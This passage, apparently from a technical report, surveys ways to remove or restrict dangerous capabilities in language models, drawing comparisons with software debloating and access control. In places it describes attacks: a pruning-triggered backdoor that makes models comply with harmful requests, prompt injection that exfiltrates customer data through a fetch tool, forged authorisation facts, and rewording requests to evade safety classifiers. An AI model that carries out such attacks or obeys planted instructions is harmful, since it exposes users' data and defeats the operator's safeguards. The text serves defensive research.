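Another approach trains the model on the dangerous material but controls where in the network the resulting knowledge is stored. During training, the gradient is used to adjust each weight to improve the model's predictions. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, restricts the adjustments from chosen texts to chosen parts of the network. The developer can then delete those parts.

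*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) describes a refinement called selective gradient masking. The developer reserves a small share of the weights in every layer for the dangerous subject. Text labelled as dangerous passes through the whole model, but only the reserved weights are updated. Text labelled as safe passes through with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text trains all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

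The researchers tried to remove biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, the model retained less biology than models trained with biology articles filtered out, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Training took about 5–6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

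The method is attractive mainly because it works even when some labels are missing. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Training on the labelled stories had concentrated Spanish in the reserved weights, so the unlabelled stories mostly updated those weights too.

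Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, took the idea to larger models. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject, alongside the core that the model always uses. The output of that part of the layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if module $i$ is present and 0 if the developer has removed it. Virology papers always train the virology module and train the core only some of the time. Raising that share makes the model better at virology but leaves more of the subject behind when the module goes.

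The researchers measured what remained with a compute ratio:

$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s}{S}$$

Here $S$ is the length of the training run for an ordinary model that saw all the data, and $s$ is the point in that run at which it predicted the subject as well as the model under test. A ratio of 0.6 means the trimmed model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Part of that score reflects general ability at English, which also helps in predicting a virology paper. In a test on children's stories, a model that had never seen stories about deadlines still scored 0.65 on them, and GRAM with its deadlines module removed scored 0.61.

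An 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data. It also took only one training run to produce every version of the model, while filtering would have needed a separate run for each. LoRA did equally well when the researchers trained a model only on safe text and put each sensitive subject in its own add-on.

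GRAM did better than filtering and LoRA when half of the training data had no labels. Its compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for each of the other two methods, which had to treat the unlabelled material as safe. Roland and colleagues think that the modules absorbed much of the unlabelled material, as in the Spanish experiment, but have not confirmed this.

In seven models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, and removal erased a greater share of the larger models' progress on virology. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better than smaller ones, in absolute terms, at the subjects removed. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of a leading model, and that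 no Claude model uses it. It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training.

### Removing a capability from a finished model

These methods all intervene in pretraining. Training a finished model to behave like one that never learned the subject may not remove the capability as thoroughly. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two were almost indistinguishable. When the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster.

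A network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies behaved alike, but only the one that started with Korean in its weights retained some of the capability. This shows that testing outputs alone cannot establish that a capability is gone.

Distillation may make unlearning harder to reverse. It trains one model to copy another's outputs, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper models. If they unlearn a subject first and then distil the result into a fresh network, the copy should behave like the unlearned model without containing its hidden knowledge. In tests on Korean and arithmetic, the copies were much harder to retrain than the unlearned models they came from, but distillation did not make up for a poor unlearning method.

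Training a fresh network is expensive, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The weights $\theta$ shrink towards zero as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. $N$ is random noise, and $\beta$ sets its size. More damage leaves less of the capability to revive but takes longer to repair. At its strongest, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

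The method worked less well for removing hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model. It slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, a trade-off similar to that of some existing methods. The researchers suspect they used too little text to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training.

Pruning, which sets chosen weights or neurons to zero, is the closest thing to deleting a function. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) scored neurons by how much they mattered for an unwanted skill compared with everything else, then removed the highest-scoring ones. This can damage the unwanted skill more than others, but the network may relearn it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned the neurons most associated with a concept and found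 that a little retraining restored performance, partly because other neurons with related meanings took over. Pruning can also undermine a model's safety training. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) cite work in which removing a carefully chosen set of weights had this effect.

### The cost of putting a capability back

These methods are easiest to compare by restoration cost, the amount of fine-tuning an attacker needs to bring a capability back to the level of a model that never lost it. Two of the studies used RMU as a common yardstick. The table gives the amount of text needed to restore the capability as a multiple of what RMU needed:

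| Method | Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million parameters | Rathi and Radford: medicine, 1.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 6.5–7 | 1.5 |
| Ignoring medical tokens in training | – | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens | – | 13 |
| Selective gradient masking | 7 | – |

Every method that intervened in pretraining beat RMU, but by varying amounts. Document filtering was at least 6.5 times as hard to reverse as RMU in one study and only 1.5 times as hard in the other. The studies used different subjects, models and filters, so neither multiple can be applied to another model.

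An attacker needed 13 million tokens of biology text to restore the model's knowledge of biology after RMU, and 92 million after selective gradient masking. These amounts are about a tenth and two thirds of the roughly 137 million tokens of biology in the original training data. Restoring the knowledge after the strictest document filter also took 92 million tokens, which suggests that masking left the model with little more knowledge of biology than if it had never been trained on the subject.

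O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest attack on the largest models. Their filtered models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology, more than ten times what the post-training defences could withstand. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and continuing it would have cost little more. The researchers expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power. The benchmark that supplied their data cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

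Roland and colleagues tested GRAM against a much weaker attacker, with about half a million tokens per subject. GRAM held up about as well as filtering, while a model that had undergone unlearning recovered most of what it had lost. This is good evidence that GRAM resists a casual attacker, but we can infer little from it about an attacker with a hundred times as much text.

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to recover medical knowledge, whichever removal method was used. The requirement fell fastest for RMU, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size. They also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that a filter misses, in which case filtering would stop improving with scale and begin to fail.

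### Why a capability is harder to delete than a function

A model's weights lack the clear boundaries that functions have in a program. Even a neuron with a single clear role, such as responding to the names of proteins, may be useful to a dietitian, a vaccine researcher and a poisoner, so deleting it would affect all three.

The training data overlap in the same way. According to Shilov and colleagues, when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering hurt chemistry and biology first. A filtered model might therefore lack the knowledge that would make it worth using for a vaccine researcher, and only more training could restore it.

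Some unwanted behaviour does not depend on specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as being rude or complying with harmful requests. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. The bank's fake fraud alert probably belongs with the tendencies, since writing one takes much the same skill as writing a real one.

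Even when knowledge is missing from the model, a user can supply it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, each of which a non-expert could answer after reading the summary of one scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this because it interfered with the model's handling of the topic, whether the facts came from training or from the prompt. Combining filtering with circuit breaking therefore protected against more attacks, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

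How much this matters depends on what the attacker lacks. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It would help more if the attacker had many papers but didn't know how to combine them, and a model that reasons better would help this attacker more. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, the lead researcher, worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

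*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model can reconstruct a removed skill by recombining harmless knowledge it has kept. For example, a capable model with no training on a particular chemical synthesis might work out the steps from general chemistry, without needing papers on it. Attackers combine gadgets in software in a similar way, but nobody can list every conclusion that follows from a chemistry textbook the way an engineer can list the gadgets in a program.

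Filtering, masking and GRAM all require pretraining. Distillation is cheaper but still costs far more than an ordinary deployer can afford. For now, a bank that wants a model without virology knowledge has to choose one whose developer has already removed it.

### What compression brings back

Operators often compress a model to save memory before they run it. If removing a capability were like deleting a function from software, compressing the model afterward should never bring the capability back.

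Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight less precisely. At four bits per weight, each weight is rounded to the nearest of 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and a weight starts at 0.41. Unlearning changes it to 0.44, and thousands of similar changes together suppress a fact. Quantization then rounds the weight to 0.4, the same value it would have had without unlearning. When the other changes are rounded away too, the model can produce the fact again.

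*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in practice. Models unlearned with methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83% after four-bit quantization. These methods make only small changes in order to protect the rest of the model, and rounding erases small changes. Even without an attacker, an operator who quantizes a model to save memory could undo the developer's work without knowing it.

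Quantizing a model should not restore knowledge that was filtered out of its training data, because the weights never held it. Quantization is therefore an easy first check on a claim that a capability has been removed. If the capability returns, training had only suppressed it. Fine-tuning may still restore a capability that quantization does not.

Pruning, which shrinks a model by zeroing the weights that contribute least, often half of all its weights, creates a different risk. Egashira and colleagues showed at ICLR 2026 that someone who publishes a model can exploit this. The attacker predicts which weights an operator will probably prune, trains harmful behaviour into the others, and uses the weights likely to be pruned to cancel it out. The published model appears normal in tests. When the operator prunes it, the cancelling weights are zeroed and the model shows the harmful behaviour.

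Egashira and colleagues tested five models and three common pruning methods. After pruning, the models complied with up to 95.7% of harmful requests. In other versions of the attack, they refused up to 98.7% of harmless requests or inserted a chosen word into up to 99.5% of their answers. The attacker did not need to know which pruning method the operator would use, because all three tend to remove the same weights. The researchers also cite earlier attacks triggered by quantization or ordinary fine-tuning.

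Debloating had a comparable side effect when trimming `curl_version` introduced new gadgets. In both cases, the removal changed what the remaining parts could do, and a test of the original would have missed the change. An operator should therefore test the compressed model that customers will use, not only the version the developer released.

The resemblance is limited. The compiler created the new gadgets by accident, and an attacker would still have needed a memory error to use them. The pruned model's behaviour was planted deliberately, and an ordinary request is enough to trigger it. Quantization differs again because it restores something the developer believed was gone, whereas a compiler cannot restore a deleted function.

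## Restricting which capabilities a request can use

Some capabilities are worth keeping, but only for some users. The bank's fraud analysts might want the assistant to write sample scam messages for staff training, but no customer should get one. The bank could restrict who can use this capability instead of deleting it. The software equivalent is isolation, which leaves the code on the machine but stops most requests from running it. An engineer can isolate a feature without being sure that nobody will ever want it, but has to decide which requests may use it and make sure the others can't.

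### Code that stays but seldom runs

A program opens files and sends data over a network through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has more than 300 of them, and attackers have used flaws in the code that handles them to take over whole machines. Linux has a filter, seccomp, that rejects any call not on a program's permitted list.

Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation*, worked out such lists for 100 common programs by tracing which system calls their code and libraries could make. The lists blocked an average of 248 of 335 calls, and all 100 programs still worked. Docker, a popular container system, blocks 49 by default. The lists still allowed more than the programs used in test runs, about 87 calls on average compared with about 14.

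The blocked code stays in the kernel, and another program with a different list can still use it. But a program that has given up a call under seccomp can never get it back. This suits a web server, which may need its most powerful calls only while it starts up, but not a device that keeps switching between tasks.

*RVDebloater* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) gives the example of a function that disarms a drone's motors. The drone needs it in Turtle mode, when it has landed upside down and has to flip itself over. In flight, the same function would make the drone fall. Ordinary debloating can't remove the function, because the drone sometimes needs it.

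RVDebloater instead gives each of the vehicle's modes its own list of permitted functions, which a monitor loads whenever the mode changes. The monitor checks every indirect call against that list. In an indirect call, the program looks up a function's address as it runs, so an attacker can use a memory error to redirect the call. The monitor also checks that each function returns to the place that called it. If a call fails the check, the vehicle switches to a fail-safe mode and, for example, lands.

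Salehi and Pattabiraman made the lists in two ways. The cautious way uses a call graph to find every function a mode could reach, and the other records the functions that run during test missions. The firmware of one type of drone contains 22,653 functions. Its automatic mode, which follows a planned route, could reach 13,520 of them but used only 2,869 in the test missions. Across all vehicles and modes, the call graph cut the available functions by an average of 41%, and the recorded missions by 85%. On two real vehicles, the monitor increased processor time by an average of 3.9% and did not lengthen the missions.

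To test the protection, the researchers planted a memory error in the firmware and used it in three attacks that called motor-stopping functions in the wrong mode. RVDebloater caught all three, but each relied on a function missing from the current mode's list. An attack that used only permitted functions would be harder to catch.

The 85% figure also needs caution because it relies on lists made from test runs. Ten missions were enough to find every function that the remaining missions used, and no mission failed. But the missions differed mainly in their routes, such as straight lines, circles and polygons, and a drone may need different code when a sensor breaks. Bilal and colleagues found that such tests missed error handling. Salehi and Pattabiraman accept that recorded lists may leave out something necessary, and suggest the call-graph lists for operators who want a larger safety margin.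 If a drone does call a wrongly blocked function, it at least enters its fail-safe mode instead of carrying on with part of its code missing.

### A separate copy for each role

Ordinary debloating of a web application keeps every feature that any user needs, so if one administrator exports spreadsheets, every user gets the export code and its flaws. In *Role Models*, Amin Azad and Nikiforakis (2023) tried giving different users different versions of the same application. They hired 60 experienced developers and administrators, 20 each for phpMyAdmin, WordPress and Magento, and recorded the code that ran while each person spent an hour on their usual tasks.

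Their system, DBLTR, groups people who used similar code into roles and builds a trimmed copy of the application for each role. A server in front of the application tracks who has logged in and sends each person's requests to the copy for their role. Visitors who haven't logged in get a public copy. The researchers chose six roles for phpMyAdmin and seven for each of the other applications, because adding more roles removed little additional code.

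They then located 50 known vulnerabilities, chosen for their severity, and checked which copies still contained the affected code:

| Application | Vulnerabilities located | Left in one trimmed copy for everyone | Left in the median role's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| phpMyAdmin | 20 | 9 | 5.5 |
| WordPress | 20 | 15 | 4 or 5 |
| Magento | 10 | 5 | 3 |

The paper's text gives four for WordPress, but its chart gives five. WordPress gained the most, although it was the hardest of the three to trim for everyone at once. Some of its administrators mainly wrote posts, while others mainly installed plugins and changed the site's appearance, so a single copy had to contain the code for both jobs.

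One of the phpMyAdmin flaws was in the export feature, which most administrators use for backups. If all users shared one copy of phpMyAdmin, that copy would almost certainly have to include the feature. But four of the 20 users never exported anything, and DBLTR put them in a role whose copy lacked it. An attacker who stole one of these four users' passwords could not exploit the flaw, though an attacker with a different administrator's password still could.

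Trimming an application for new users is difficult because nobody has recorded what they need. The researchers left out one person at a time and checked whether a single copy trimmed for the other 19 would have had everything that person needed. It would have for 60–70% of the phpMyAdmin and WordPress users, but not for most Magento users. To avoid missing features, an administrator could start new staff on the full application and trim it later, but this leaves them exposed to every flaw in the meantime.

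### Tools that the assistant doesn't need

In a system built around a language model, the closest match to an unused function is an unused tool. A tool is ordinary software that the model can call, for example to look up a transaction or block a card. Because tools have names and clear boundaries, the bank can list them all and disconnect the ones it doesn't need, which it can't do with the skills in the model's weights.

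OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, covers the problem in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. Excessive agency is the weakness that lets a model do damage when its output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever made the model go wrong. One cause of excessive agency is excessive functionality, meaning tools that can do more than the system's job requires. Examples include plugins that developers tried out and never disconnected, which resemble Knight's Power Peg.

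OWASP advises developers to give a model only the tools it needs, and to limit what each tool can do. For example, a system that does not need to fetch web pages should not have a tool for fetching them. Even though such a tool only reads, an attacker could use it to steal data. The attacker could hide an instruction in a document that makes the model request a web address containing a customer's account details, and the request would send those details to the attacker's server.

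A fixed list of tools can still include more than a particular step needs. If the assistant sometimes makes payments, it needs a payment tool, but not while it summarises last month's transactions, when it might also read the malicious payment reference that a stranger sent with a penny. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, therefore propose choosing the available tools at each step.

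Their method starts from a description of each tool, covering the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it produces, its level of risk, and any facts that must be established before the agent has permission to use it. A planner finds a sequence of tools that leads from the current state to the user's goal. The agent, a model that acts through tools, then sees only the tools that pass a gate:

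$$V_t = \{\, t_i \in F_t : \rho_i = \text{low} \ \text{ or } \ \alpha_i \subseteq s_t \,\}$$

Here $F_t$ is the set of tools that come next in the plan, and $\rho_i$ is the risk of tool $t_i$. The set $\alpha_i$ holds the facts that authorise the tool, and $s_t$ holds the facts established so far. For the bank, the payment tool might require the fact "customer confirmed payment", which is established only when the customer presses a button in the banking app. Until then, the payment tool is unavailable, so an instruction hidden in a payment reference cannot make the model use it.

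The planner also tries to avoid risky tools. It gives each possible sequence a score and picks the lowest:

$$\text{score} = C + \lambda R$$

Here $C$ is the total cost of the steps, $R$ is the total risk of the tools, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to risk. In the experiments, each step cost 1, and the risk was 0, 1 or 4 for low-, medium- and high-risk tools. Suppose one route takes two steps, one of them high-risk and the other low-risk, and another route takes five low-risk steps. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the short route scores 4 and the long one 5, so the planner picks the short route. If the gate then withholds the risky tool, the agent may be unable to continue. With $\lambda = 2$, the short route scores 10, so the planner picks the long one. In Iyer and Babu's tests, about one task in nine failed at $\lambda = 0.5$, and none failed at $\lambda = 2$.

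The researchers compared this method with looser ways of choosing tools from a set of about 100 for email, calendars and files. They ran 182 ordinary tasks and 240 trials in which an email or file contained an instruction to misuse a dangerous tool:

| Tools the agent sees | Medium- or high-risk tools visible per step | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26 | 100% | 100% |
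| The ten that best match the request's wording | 2.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Those that could run at this point | 1.51 | 75% | 100% |
| Those the plan needs next | 0.20 | 25% | 100% |
| Those the plan needs next, with the gate ($\lambda = 2$) | 0.18 | 0% | 100% |

The agent in these trials was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction it could, so the 100% in the first row is a worst case and doesn't show how often a real model would obey. The design almost guarantees the 0%, because an agent can't call a tool that the server won't run. The second row is more informative, because matching tools to the wording of the request hid about nine in ten risky tools but stopped none of the attacks. Software debloaters similarly removed thousands of gadgets but left the few that an attacker needed.

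Seven language models, including three Claude models, had the same results, 25% and 0%, under the two strictest methods. The exact match is less impressive because a quarter of the test tasks contained a dangerous shortcut that the looser method left visible, and the test forced the models to pick a tool at each step wherever their interface allowed it. Iyer and Babu wrote the tools, tasks and attacks themselves, and they call the lack of an independent test the most important gap.

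The gate also stops protecting the customer once it opens. Suppose she confirms a payment to her landlord, and the assistant then reads a payment reference containing an instruction to use a different account number. The payment tool is now available, and the gate doesn't check the number. Iyer and Babu list wrong inputs to an authorised tool among the attacks their method doesn't prevent, so the bank's payment software would have to compare the account number with the one she confirmed.

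### Stronger models for vetted users

Restricting tools limits what a model can do to other systems, but not what it can tell a user. To limit that too, developers have begun to give users different levels of access to their strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic describes the two as "the same underlying model", with some safeguards lifted for Mythos users.

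In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. According to Anthropic, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. At launch it affected most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, and Anthropic has since changed the biology safeguards to reduce these false alarms (*Claude Fable 5.2*).

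The exceptions can differ by subject. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones, much as DBLTR gives each role its own features. OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber skills only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

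Sending a request to a weaker model gives firmer protection than training the stronger one to refuse, because no rewording can make Opus, the weaker model, give an answer it is unable to produce. But Fable, the stronger model, still has the capability and receives any request that the classifiers miss.

The classifiers kept Fable from making progress on offensive cyber tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent all universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take so much time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. To help detect them, it keeps all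 traffic to these models for 30 days.

These results are encouraging for a first release, but the developer is reporting on its own product. A thousand hours of testing is also little compared with public use, since a thousand curious users would match it in an hour.

Access to the less restricted model depends on knowing who the user is. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government later allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026) and lifted the controls on June 30.

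Anthropic could vet a limited number of organisations, but it could not sort all its users by information it had never collected. Vetting an organisation also doesn't guarantee that only its staff will use the account. According to a headline in the trade publication VKTR, an unauthorized group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after a launch.

Neither the classifiers nor the vetting would restrict a thief who copied the weights. Because both products use the same model, a stolen copy of Fable would presumably have all of Mythos's abilities. A developer could avoid this by giving the public a copy with the sensitive parameters deleted, as GRAM allows, but would then have to run separate copies.

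### Turning down the model itself

Rauba and colleagues want to restrict what each request can use within a single model. In their work on least-privilege language models, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, they divide the job among three parts. A monitor collects signals about the request, such as its wording or the user's role. An allocator turns these signals into a privilege level, $g$. An enforcer then limits the model's internal computation to that level while it answers. At the bank, a customer's question about overdrafts might get a low $g$ and a fraud analyst's request a higher one, but the same weights would serve both.

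The enforcer is the hard part, because a network has no list of capabilities to switch off. Rauba and colleagues use the fact that much of a model's work consists of multiplying activations by matrices, which are grids of weights. They replace a matrix $W$ with the product of two others, $B$ and $A$, and use only the first $g$ columns of $B$ and the first $g$ rows of $A$:

$$W(g) = B_g A_g = \sum_{i=1}^{g} b_i a_i$$

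Each row $a_i$ detects one pattern in the incoming activations, and the matching column $b_i$ determines what the layer writes when that pattern is present. Lowering $g$ drops the last patterns first, and raising it again restores them. The matrix keeps its size, so the rest of the model works as before.

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, the money paid into an account and the money paid out, and its matrices are

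$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $A$ adds the two numbers and the second row subtracts them. At the two settings, the layer's weights are

$$W(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

One customer pays in 3 and takes out 1, and another pays in 1 and takes out 3. With $g = 2$, the layer turns $(3, 1)$ into $(10, 6)$ and $(1, 3)$ into $(6, 10)$, so a later layer can distinguish the customer who is saving from the one who is overspending. With $g = 1$, both become $(8, 8)$. The two numbers add up to 16 at either setting, so the output still shows how much money moved, but with $g = 1$ it no longer shows in which direction.

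A request that needs only the total would therefore work at the lower setting, and one that needs the direction would fail. But real models also pass the original numbers along the residual stream, so a later layer might still recover the difference. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that restricting one layer may not fully remove a capability, because its computation may be spread across several layers.

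In an ordinary model, the last columns and rows may be essential, and cutting them off ruins its output. The researchers therefore train the model further before using the method. At each training step, they measure its errors at the full setting and at a randomly chosen lower one, then adjust the weights to reduce both. The trained models lost performance gradually as $g$ fell.

### What the small models showed

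Rauba and colleagues ran their main tests of allocators on Pythia-1B, a model with one billion parameters. One task was to decide whether a string of brackets was properly closed. At low settings, the model still handled short strings but made more mistakes on long, deeply nested ones. The researchers then compared several rules for choosing $g$, averaging the results over three target levels of accuracy:

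| How the allocator chooses $g$ | Average $g$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the maximum | 2,048 | 99% |
| Always the minimum tested | 128 | 87% |
| One fixed level, chosen beforehand | 469 | 91% |
| Starts low and rises in steps if the model is unsure | 240 | 90% |
| Starts low and jumps to the maximum if the model is unsure | 315 | 90% |

Raising $g$ in steps gave nearly the same accuracy as the fixed level with about half the average privilege, though the model sometimes had to process the same question several times.

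This method saves capacity well but is a poor way to keep a dangerous skill from an attacker, because the allocator grants more privilege when the model is unsure of its answer. A question about making a weapon is likely to be harder than one about overdrafts, so it would probably get more privilege. A secure allocator would need to consider who is asking and why. Rauba and colleagues allow for such signals in their design but used only the prompt in their tests.

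A low $g$ doesn't always mean a weak model, either. Llama-3.2-1B still scored 96–98% on all three of the researchers' test tasks with $g$ at a sixteenth of its full setting. An operator who saw only $g$ couldn't tell how little the restriction had achieved. In principle, a lower setting might even weaken a model's refusals before it weakens the skill they block, as pruning sometimes does.

A second set of tests came closer to removing a chosen subject. The researchers converted parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, and trained it on about a billion tokens of general text. They then lowered $g$ in one part at a time and measured the model's performance on multiple-choice questions in several school and university subjects. Most changes made little difference, but a few harmed performance in some subjects much more than in others.

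Next, an automatic search looked for combinations of these changes that would lower the model's performance on the unwanted subjects and spare the rest. It found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology, without noticeably harming performance on the subjects the researchers wanted to keep. This is the paper's most promising result for the bank, since it suggests that $g$ can be a set of separate controls instead of a single one. But a model this small contains little knowledge of chemistry, and a larger one might spread that knowledge across many more of its parts.

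The researchers also tested whether a lower setting removes a skill or only hides it. They told Pythia to ignore the bracket question and write a poem about the moon, and its accuracy fell almost to chance. At high settings, a simple classifier could still read the right answer from the last layer's activations, so the model had computed it without outputting it. At settings of 64 or less, the classifier did little better than guessing.

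A low enough setting does more than stop the model from giving the answer. The test doesn't rule out that earlier layers contained the information, or that the last layer contained it in a form too complicated for a simple classifier to detect. At those settings, the model also couldn't answer the question when asked normally, so the setting had removed the useful skill along with the hidden one.

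Rauba and colleagues are not entirely consistent about how secure this is. In an appendix, they argue that repeated questioning cannot recover a suppressed capability unless the allocator raises the setting. But in their impact statement, they warn that suppressed capabilities "may be recoverable under adaptive prompting or downstream fine-tuning". Their experiments did not include an attacker, so they do not settle the question. The warning seems justified, given how little retraining it took to revive skills in other models.

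### Two ways around a restriction

The division into allocator and enforcer is also useful outside Rauba and colleagues' models. Every system that keeps a capability but restricts its use needs a way to decide which requests qualify and a way to enforce that decision, and an attacker can target either.

The decision about which tools a request can use is often the easier target, because the attacker supplies some of the information it is based on. Iyer and Babu tested this by letting an attacker use planted instructions to forge the facts that authorise a tool. The gate still worked as designed, but because it relied on the forged facts, the share of successful attacks rose from 0% to 25%, the same as without the gate.

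Amin Azad and Nikiforakis describe a slower version of the same trick. While DBLTR is recording how the public uses a website, an attacker could visit and use a vulnerable feature. DBLTR would then count the feature as one the public needs and keep it in the public copy, where the attacker could exploit it. They suggest recording an automated crawler's visits instead of real ones. On a drone, someone who could send a command to change mode would presumably get the new mode's functions too, since the monitor loads that mode's list.

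The bank can make the decision harder to influence by basing it on facts that a user cannot establish by typing. The allocator should ignore a customer's written claim that she works in the fraud department, but a login from a staff account is much better evidence. This won't help when the decision depends on the meaning of the request, as it does for Fable's classifiers. An attacker can keep rewording the request until a classifier misclassifies it, and can practise on harmless examples first.

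Attacking the enforcer requires more access but no persuasion. RVDebloater assumes that the attacker doesn't have full control of the vehicle's system, and Iyer and Babu assume that the server will refuse any tool not on the current list. Anyone who can change a least-privilege language model's computation can set $g$ to its maximum. This would be easier than any of the attacks on unlearned models, because it needs no training data and no search for a steering direction. The method therefore doesn't protect an open-weight model from people who download it.

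Rauba and colleagues want a restriction that the operator can lift for the next request. This makes the method attractive but also causes the weakness, because everything needed to lift the restriction has to stay available. With seccomp, by contrast, an intruder who takes over a restricted program can't restore the system calls the program has given up. DBLTR is in between, because the full set of features exists somewhere in the deployment, but each role's copy runs in its own container without the code for the other roles.

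A bank could similarly serve customers from a machine that holds only a model without the sensitive parameters, and keep the full model on another machine for its analysts. An intruder on the customers' machine could not then enable those parameters by changing a setting. The bank would have to obtain a trimmed model and pay for two models, and an attacker with an analyst's password could still use the full one.

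## Working out which capabilities an attacker can reach

Removing or restricting a capability costs money and often makes the model less useful, so defenders would like to start with the capabilities that attackers can reach. Software engineers sort known flaws this way because they usually receive far more warnings than they have time to investigate.

### Following the calls

A reachability tool begins at the program's entry points, such as the function that runs at start-up, and follows the call graph from each function to the ones it calls. If it reaches a function with a known flaw, an engineer needs to examine the flaw. Otherwise, the tool reports the flaw as unreachable, and the engineer normally moves on.

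A chain of calls can lead from one package into another. *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation* (Mir, Keshani and Proksch, 2023) gives the example of a program that calls a function in package B, which leads to a flawed function in package C. The program's developers may never have heard of package C. The researchers examined about three million releases of Java packages and found that roughly 1.1 million depended on code with a known flaw, mostly through another package. Only 1.2% of those had a chain of calls leading to the flawed code. A scanner that compared only package names and versions would have raised about 80 warnings for each one where the calls led to the flawed code.

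This saves a lot of work, provided the call graph contains every arrow. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, ran programs to check whether it does. If a function runs, it was reachable, so a tool that had marked it unreachable was wrong.

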